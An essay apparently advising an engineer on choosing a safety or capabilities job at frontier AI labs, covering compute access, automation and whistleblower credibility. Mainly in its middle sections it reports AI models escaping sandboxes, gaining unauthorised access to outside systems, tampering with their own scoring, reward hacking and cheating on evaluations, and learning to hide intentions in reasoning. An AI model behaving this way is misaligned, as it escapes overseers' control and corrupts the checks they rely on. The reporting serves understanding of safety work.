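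Nanda's team has tried to get interpretability methods into Google's products, and he learned that the people responsible for a frontier model have four questions about any safety method. The same questions apply to most product changes, so an engineer who learns to answer them well has learned a large part of implementation.

They want to know whether the method works on a problem they care about. Reducing some unusual behaviour in a small open model isn't yet enough. The researcher has to show that the behaviour matters in the company's own model and that the method reduces it there.

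They also ask about side effects, which Nanda thinks academic researchers often neglect. Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of requests for help with cybercrime and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a paper that might look impressive. But if only one request in 10,000 is criminal, then a million requests contain 100 criminal ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones. More than 99% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong, and the company would probably refuse to use it. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare.)

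Running cost is easier to estimate. Extra training examples add almost nothing to it, but a second large model that reads every request could be expensive.

Researchers are most likely to overlook how much work a technique takes to implement. Nanda's example was based on Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic turned up one of its internal features. He imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", in which Google would turn up a feature for ethical behaviour. This would add very little computation, but engineers would have to insert it into code that they had carefully optimised to do something else. Every other team that uses the code would then have to check whether the change affected its own work.

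A classifier that only reads the model's finished answer would meet less resistance, because it doesn't change the model. Shah made the same point about Gemini, saying that his colleagues can update filters outside the model much more easily than its weights, although filters can't solve every problem. A new model architecture would be even harder to get adopted, since the pretraining team and almost everyone else would have to agree to it.

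The engineer could learn all this without taking a capabilities job. She could test her methods on ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, and ask the people who run the model what an extra check would cost. She could also write the production code herself. Nanda has found that busy engineers are much more willing to accept a finished change than to build something because a safety researcher promises it is a good idea.

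It also helps to start with something other teams already want. A product team might welcome a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, because reward hacking makes the product worse. Once the monitor is running, the safety team can extend it to look for more dangerous behaviour, which is easier than persuading people to adopt a new system.

People can learn this work in two groups within Google DeepMind's safety staff. Arthur Conmy runs a team that develops interpretability tools for use in Google's models. Vikrant Varma runs a small engineering team that speeds up the research of everyone else in AGI safety. Nanda said Varma's team would welcome strong engineers who know nothing about research or machine learning, particularly if they already work at Google. This suggests production experience from ordinary software jobs is valuable to safety teams, even when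 it has nothing to do with making models more capable.

Not everyone on a safety team gets this experience. Most of Nanda's colleagues do research and engineering that a few senior people then use to argue for changes. And however well the engineer learns what the pretraining team will accept, she won't have trained a frontier model from the start, which her later work might require.

### How automation changes the value of each skill

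The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI agents took it over. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Evidence from 2026 supports some of these predictions, but most of that evidence is Anthropic's description of its own product.

In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction. It doesn't yet work without people in any area the company measured.

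Anthropic compiled these figures, including its own estimate of 26%, from Slack messages and other internal records. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures, but they have not yet reported.

Writing code is the skill losing value fastest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic admits this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

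Staff estimates of productivity need even more caution. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The March poll may have some of the same problems.

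Knowing what code should do has held its value better than knowing how to write it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to program. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Beginners at a task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of it. A background in software made much less difference to the success rate.

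Claude itself rated the users' expertise in that study, and most of the users didn't work at a frontier company. Still, the result fits what MATS heard about senior engineers noticing when AI has designed a program badly, while junior engineers often accept the design. Familiarity with a company's systems counts as expertise here, so production experience should remain useful even to someone who no longer writes the code.

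Debugging looks less secure from automation. Nanda predicted in 2025 that senior engineering skills would be much harder to automate than the rest. But Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two or three days. One success doesn't show how often Claude fails, but capabilities engineers have been in the best position to learn from this kind of problem. If Claude can solve many such problems, the pretraining job loses part of its advantage.

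Claude has also become very good at making training code run faster. On a test with a small model, its average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speed-up.

Alignment research is also exposed to automation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. The work came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose what to try next. The agents never saw the test questions, and any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities failed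 the evaluation.

For seven of the problems, the study also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. They had already read the published research, so an experienced person's suggestion may have added little.

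The result applies only to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues found that when agents had a single benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalize, so people had to supply several good benchmarks. New problems in frontier models may have none. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Evaluation design, threat modelling and suspicion of good results therefore become more valuable as agents do more of the research, and safety teams teach these skills best.

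Implementation skills may also remain useful. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so there was still work for people who understand those models.

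In security, finding vulnerabilities is becoming easier than fixing them. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project, and that defenders now struggle to fix them quickly enough. An engineer who can get a large organisation to fix vulnerabilities has a more durable skill than one who can only find them.

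It is harder to say how long research taste will remain valuable. Anthropic describes it as a human advantage only "for now". The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude's choices are improving, but this doesn't show that it has better taste than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when they had chosen badly.

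Automation may also make these skills harder to acquire. One Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months, which is fine for someone who learned to program long ago. Nanda advises people who are still learning to program to write the code themselves and use AI only as a tutor. Before accepting either offer, the engineer should ask which decisions a new hire would make herself, because a job in which she mainly approves Claude's work could teach her much less than advertised.

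## Access to models, compute and information

The engineer's two offers come from the same company, but the jobs may not give her the same access. Companies ration chips among their teams, limit who can access a model's weights, and sometimes keep whole projects secret from most of their staff.

Employees at frontier AI companies can have five main kinds of access: to unreleased models, compute, code and training recipes (the data, settings and methods that produce a model), internal forecasts and results, and decision-makers. A team can have plenty of one kind of access and very little of another.

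### Unreleased models and training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on the resources safety staff can use. A month before it was published, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured environment outside the company had left the models connected to the internet. The paper describes what Anthropic's staff had done about such behaviour before and after the incidents.

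In one experiment, researchers tested how learning to cheat in training affects a model. They collected 80 of Anthropic's own reinforcement learning environments. Models had cheated in some of them during real training runs, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest. The researchers then trained a model in the class of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on all 80. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved as much.

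An outside researcher could have built environments that reward cheating but couldn't have used the ones in which a commercial model learned to cheat. Anthropic's staff also ran monitors over transcripts from tests of unreleased models, told such models to try to escape from their sandboxes, and used interpretability methods to investigate the July incidents. Its safety staff seem to have much of the same access to unreleased models and reinforcement learning environments as their capabilities colleagues. However, Anthropic wrote this account itself, and it describes what some employees did, so it doesn't show what every new hire can access.

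Permission to use a model also differs from permission to copy it. In an effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access (permanent permission, rather than permission for a particular task) to systems that hold weights or customer data. Pretraining engineers could lose this access as easily as alignment researchers.

### The Superalignment team's compute

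Compute is harder to share than a model, because a chip running a safety experiment can't run anything else at the same time. OpenAI promised compute to its Superalignment team and then withheld it, which is the best-documented case of a company doing this to safety work.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

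In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

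Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and three other board members voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Several later left OpenAI. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its wider research efforts.

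In a later *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

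Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, so the two investigations may not be independent. But Leike complained publicly, and no source in either investigation said that the team got its 20%.

OpenAI could argue that it hadn't technically broken the promise when it closed the team. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team receiving 1–2% in its first year would have been on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so its researchers never got the compute due in the fourth year.

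The promised compute would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If 103,000 is roughly what OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, a fifth of that is 20,600 chips, which would have been about 5% of its compute in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. This growth can't explain the reported 1–2%, however, because the team closed in May 2024.

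An engineer considering a safety job should therefore ask how many chips the team has this quarter, who decides on requests for more, and how often that person refused last year. A team is also in a stronger position to ask for compute if its tests have to finish before a release. OpenAI could release its next product without Superalignment's results, because that team studied systems that didn't exist yet.

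OpenAI said it would move in that direction. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for placing safety researchers in the main research organisation, while accepting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. This arrangement could give safety researchers more access to the company's code and to the people who train its models, but it could also leave them with managers whose main concern is the next release.

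The Decoder reported that Altman has since defended changing his commitments by saying that the field changes extremely quickly. According to Tech Brew, he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither remark would help a researcher plan an experiment that needs several years of compute.

### Compute, staff and testing time since 2025

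It is hard to establish how much compute and staff time frontier companies now devote to safety, but counting publications gives an indirect measure. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the safety share of research outputs from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic over time, using an AI model to sort their titles by topic. Comparisons between the companies are unreliable because Google DeepMind's list consists of papers, while the other two lists come from the companies' websites. The method probably also overstates the safety share at all three, since companies have more reason to keep capabilities research secret.

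Some safety teams have grown, according to the few staff numbers available. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was about the fourth person on Anthropic's interpretability team, which he thought had more than 25 members by September 2025. That would make just one of Anthropic's safety teams about as large as Superalignment was when it closed. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

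Staff can also move to safety work temporarily. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves together with the pauses that followed the July incidents, but according to Anthropic, most of the effort came before those incidents. The moves are not evidence that the company permanently enlarged its safety staff.

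In a more serious incident that summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. When it announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company then required stricter security for all work on its new Astra models, and many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to the new systems. OpenAI said it was prioritizing safety and alignment workloads. For a few weeks, alignment researchers may have found it easier to run their experiments than people assigned to the company's biggest training run did.

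In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitors in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This 20% is unrelated to the Superalignment promise. Heath (2026) explained in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that it is a share of the inference being monitored, not of all the company's internal inference. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its internal inference, for example, the monitors would add only 2% to the total. The monitors themselves use this compute, so safety researchers can't use it for experiments.

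Evidence on testing time is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff noticed signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that never mentioned one. By spring, teams were producing new environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, during which its checks flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

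Anthropic has sometimes delayed capabilities work to give safety checks time to catch up, but it later admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as that in the July incidents. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets.

Safety teams also depend on senior people to argue for them, as Superalignment depended on Sutskever. By August 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, had left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their departures don't prove that any team lost compute, but they are a reason for the engineer to ask who now argues for the team she would join.

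### Secrets kept from other employees

An employee can have access to a model without being told how colleagues made it. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, partly because it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

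One of the measures was "information tenting", under which employees can work on or discuss a project only if the company has cleared them for it. While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, o1 (codenamed Strawberry), staff had to check that everyone nearby had clearance before discussing it in shared offices. One person told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing". Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeats the remark and adds that OpenAI has since refined the system. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the barriers applied even to senior staff and slowed collaboration between teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives a similar account. All four articles draw on the *Financial Times*, so they count as one piece of evidence.

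It is unclear whether safety teams were cleared to work on restricted projects. Some safety staff probably were, at least for part of the work, because someone has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Testers need to use the model, but they don't need to know which data or training methods produced it, so a company could give them access to the model while withholding that information.

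Some safety questions, though, require a researcher to see how a model was trained. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and safety teams read this working for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes the working itself, a model may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI said in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey that it had found limited cases of such training in some released models and had corrected them. Anthropic found the same mistake in a fraction of its own runs and traced it to faulty configurations. Whoever investigated these cases must have been able to examine the systems that assign rewards, which suggests that people doing safety work at both companies have access to parts of the reinforcement learning process. The cases are much weaker evidence of access to pretraining, where companies guard their methods closely and safety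 staff need the details less often.

The same barriers affect capabilities staff. A pretraining engineer outside the Strawberry project may have known less about o1 than a safety tester with clearance. An engineer choosing between a safety role and a capabilities role would benefit from asking which projects she would be cleared for in each, because she can't tell from the team names.

### Where safety staff see more

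A pretraining engineer who works only on the system that feeds data to the chips may rarely see the finished model misbehave. People who evaluate models look for failures in several generations of them, often with the safeguards turned off. Anthropic's environment reviewers could compare faults across the company's whole production mix, while most of the engineers who built the environments probably knew mainly their own.

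Security staff can have an even wider view, because they need to know which people and agents use which systems. Anthropic's effort in April included blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and making internal services verify each other's identity. To make changes like these, engineers have to learn how the company's systems connect. Few pretraining engineers would have a reason to learn this, and even fewer are on a team that can interrupt everyone else's work.

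Safety staff have less of this advantage over reinforcement learning engineers, who also watch models fail every day, than over pretraining specialists. They also see only what somebody has decided to record and review. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Employees are also no longer the only people with access to evaluation results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four outside organisations working on the company's premises.

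Safety staff may also learn more about how a company makes decisions, because they often need agreement from other teams. Nanda said that leaders of large companies delegate decisions to many busy people, each protecting something different, and that disagreements move up to more senior managers until someone can settle them. Newcomers, he said, tend to imagine one decision-maker with one goal. He also thinks he was badly wrong to expect that somebody would already have introduced any safety measure worth money, because hardly anyone has the job of looking for such opportunities across the whole company. A safety researcher who looks for them will meet many more decision-makers than an engineer whose work stays within one training run.

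Meeting company leaders doesn't give a safety employee power over them. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also couldn't tell which internal body, if any, can stop a Google DeepMind release without executive approval.

### The teams compared

In the table, "D" marks access that company documents or people with direct knowledge have described at one or more companies. "I" marks access inferred from the kind of work the team does. The entries describe typical roles, and a particular team may have more or less access.

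| | Alignment | Interpretability | Security | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Tests and retrains them (D) | Examines their internal activity (D) | Controls access to weights (D); uses models to attack the company's own defences (D) | Builds and trains them (D) |
| Compute | Has a limited budget (I); OpenAI refused requests for more in 2023–24 (D) | Enough to run large models and store their activity (D) | Enough for monitoring and testing (I) | Has the largest runs (D) |
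| Code and training recipes | Reinforcement learning environments (D); little of the pretraining recipe (I) | Code for running models (D); little of the pretraining recipe (I) | Infrastructure across the company (D); little of the recipe (I) | Own part in detail (D); other parts depend on clearance (I) |
| Forecasts and results | Failures found before release (D); company plans only in part (I) | Results of safety audits (D) | Break-in attempts and agents' actions (D) | Early signs of how good the next model will be (I) |
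| People who decide | Advises on releases, but leaders can overrule it (D) | Mostly through senior colleagues (D) | Can interrupt other teams' work in an emergency (D) | Close to the managers of the main runs (I) |

Pretraining and infrastructure teams clearly have the most access to compute and know the most about the pretraining recipe. Access to unreleased models differs less between teams. Evaluation and security staff often have better access to information about failures and company-wide systems.

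### What remains after she leaves

The engineer loses her access when she leaves the job, so extra chips add to her career capital only if she used them to gain something lasting, such as a published result or a better sense of which experiments work at scale. OpenAI's refusals of compute could therefore have hurt the Superalignment researchers' careers as well as their research, because they left without the ambitious results those projects might have produced.

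Some of what an engineer learns at a frontier company would go out of date quickly. Anthropic rebuilt its reinforcement learning systems in April 2026, so an engineer who left in March knows code that the company no longer uses. Knowing why the systems had to be rebuilt would stay useful for much longer. Environments were arriving faster than people could review them, and some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A regulator who knew this would ask a company how many warnings its reviewers reject, a question that applies whatever software the company uses. 80,000 Hours likewise lists a close understanding of the pressures inside frontier companies as a benefit of working at one.

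Confidentiality may reduce the pretraining job's advantage. A company has commercial reasons to keep its pretraining recipe secret, so the engineer couldn't publish it or share it with a new employer. Companies publish some of their safety failures, as Anthropic did in August, and former employees can discuss whatever is public. Safety staff also keep secrets, such as unpatched security holes and the details of dangerous tests.

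She could still use secret knowledge without disclosing it. If she later worked for a government that was checking whether companies complied with a limit on training, her pretraining experience would help her recognise an implausible claim about a training run and decide which records to request. The alignment job would give her less of that knowledge, even if she had access to every model the company made.

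## Credibility with colleagues, governments and the public

Suppose that in ten years the engineer tells a regulator that a company's new model is too dangerous to release. Some of her evidence may be secret, and the rest may be hard for an outsider to check, so the regulator has to decide how much to trust her. An executive, a newspaper editor or a nonprofit thinking of hiring her would face a similar decision, but each would have different reasons to believe or doubt her. The alignment job could therefore make her more credible to one of them than the pretraining job would, and less credible to another.

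### Warnings against one's own interest

Some people in online AI safety forums expect the pretraining job to give her more credibility. They argue that colleagues and outsiders can easily dismiss a safety specialist's warning because worrying about safety is her job. An engineer who builds the models has no professional reason to exaggerate the danger and could lose money and interesting work if the company slowed down, so people may find her warnings harder to ignore.

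Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this mechanism in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They had students read arguments, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor, about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

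*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, 1978) distinguishes two reasons for discounting a speaker. Listeners may suspect that her background has given her a one-sided view of the facts (knowledge bias), or that she knows the facts but has a reason not to report them honestly (reporting bias). Speakers were more convincing when they took a position that seemed unlikely given their own background or audience.

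If the engineer takes the alignment job and later warns of a catastrophe, listeners may suspect knowledge bias, since she will have spent years looking for failures alongside others doing the same. The pretraining job would largely protect her from that suspicion. It would give her no advantage on reporting bias, because employees in both jobs usually own shares and would lose money if the company slowed down. But if she wanted to tell a regulator that a feared model was safe, she would be more convincing as an alignment researcher.

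A speaker's credibility depends on what listeners think her interests are. AI companies have talked about AI's threat to humanity, and Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that sceptics see such talk as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Someone who believes that would treat an extinction warning from a pretraining engineer with company shares as advertising.

The rival view is that people believe safety staff because risk is their field. An alignment researcher can describe how she tested a model for deception and what she found, while a pretraining engineer may have only an opinion on the subject. A safety researcher's resignation can also be informative in itself. When researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, 10News' *AI safety shake-up* emphasised that they had been responsible for building the guardrails, and asked whether commercial pressure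 was beginning to outweigh safety. A resignation from a pretraining team wouldn't raise that question so directly.

### Legislators

None of the four witnesses at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024 appeared as a capabilities engineer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris. The senators' introductions, which Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, describe their work. Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which became the Superalignment team. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board but never worked on its models. Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Meta, and Mitchell, a former Google researcher, specialised in the ethical development of AI.

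Senator Josh Hawley said the four witnesses were worth listening to because they had been inside the companies and didn't have the same "vested interest" in a rosy picture as the executives who had testified earlier. Those executives, he said, always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. Senator Richard Blumenthal described all four witnesses as having been involved in developing AI, which overstates the role of one who had sat on a board. Neither senator seemed to care which kind of team a witness came from. The engineer could meet Hawley's standard after either job, provided she had left and had little to gain.

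Her team would matter more to what she could say. Some of what Saunders told the senators could have come from almost anyone at OpenAI. He thought it plausible that a company could build AGI within three years. He also said in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen GPT-4. A security engineer could have explained that weakness in more detail. But Saunders also described the Superalignment team's struggle for resources, and his job gave him an authority on that subject that a pretraining engineer would have lacked, although the engineer would have been the better witness on how quickly the next model was improving.

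The New York City Council held a similar hearing on 5 October 2026. The former employees who received the most coverage were Jacob Coxon, Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo. Turner had been an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Kokotajlo had been on OpenAI's safety team, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Coxon that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon, who had worked in pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is the only clear example of a capabilities researcher at either hearing.

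Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the companies sent people who work on risk and policy: Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). She spoke very differently about the former employees, saying before the hearing that whistleblowers were the reason the world knew about the dangers of AI.

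Legislators in both places distinguished much more sharply between current and former employees than between safety and capabilities staff. This doesn't show they would find the two kinds of former employee equally persuasive, since they can only invite people who are willing to testify, and people who join safety teams are more likely to have been worried in the first place. The witnesses may also have had little influence, because New York's council was already considering rules on disclosure, outside approval of AI systems and rewards for whistleblowers.

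### Journalists and the public

Coxon's resignation is the best evidence for the view that a worried capabilities researcher is harder to dismiss. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that he had spent three years doing pretraining research and that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response with the responses to earlier resignations. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post in May 2024 by Jan Leike of OpenAI's Superalignment team received 6.1 million. In February 2026, a post by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team received about one million in its first 48 hours.

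Coxon also fits the theory in other ways. Hardly anyone outside the companies had heard of him. A former OpenAI colleague described him to the *Wall Street Journal* as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety, and he had stayed in pretraining even after a friend argued that the work could be dangerous for the world. Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation by saying the very people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future, which is close to the forum argument. But Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so he didn't need persuading.

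Lichtenberg attributes the response mainly to timing. When Leike resigned, there was little organised opposition to data centres. By September 2026, at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one built near them, and AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' computers all summer. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. Whether an early post starts a cascade can depend on which accounts happen to share it, and a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one.

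The view counts are also weak evidence because fame, employer and luck can apparently make a large difference on their own. Leike and Sharma both came from safety teams, but Leike's post had about six times as many views. The counts may cover different lengths of time. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI and won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. If a technical background were enough to draw a response like the one Coxon got, Hinton's departure should already have drawn one.

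Coxon's audience may not have noticed what kind of team he came from. His post mentioned pretraining, but most people don't know what that is. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* called Coxon and the other former employees who testified "AI safety researchers". This is partly right, since The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. But if readers thought he had always been a safety researcher, his background outside safety can't be why they believed him.

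Coxon also had support from safety specialists. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team for METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate or the companies slow down together. A journalist who doubted whether a pretraining researcher could judge the danger could now quote specialists who agreed with Coxon.

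Those specialists also had more to say about safety work than Coxon did. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that racing would force it to do so later. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he claimed that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake. That is a reasonable argument, but he lacked the kind of first-hand evidence that Saunders had about Superalignment.

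Coxon's background didn't protect him from suspicion either. Although his job gave critics no grounds to dismiss him, they were evidently able to do so by pointing to his allies. Supporters of faster AI development called his resignation part of a plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They pointed out that nonprofits long worried about AI had spread his message, some with funders linked to effective altruism. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked people in AI safety for advice.

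It is also unclear how many minds he changed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Chance alone could produce a three-point rise between polls of this size. The hacking incidents and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown could also have contributed.

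More general polls suggest that anyone still working for an AI company starts at a disadvantage. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of 1,001 American voters surveyed by YouGov didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The think tank that commissioned the survey favours a cautious approach to AI. In September 2026, 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, found that people tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. These results concern companies and executives, so they don't show whether the public would trust an alignment researcher more than a pretraining engineer.

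### The July 2026 letter

A letter with many signatories could in principle separate the effect of a person's team on their credibility from the effect of fame or timing. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but doesn't say how many signatories had safety roles and how many had capabilities roles.

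The letter had so many signatories that it probably included a good number of each. If so, it combined the two claims to credibility, as Coxon and Hubinger did in September. It also had far more senior support than Coxon had when he posted, yet Lichtenberg thinks the political response to Coxon was faster and more bipartisan. A single person's story at the right moment apparently mattered more than seniority and numbers, and neither of the engineer's offers would guarantee her that.

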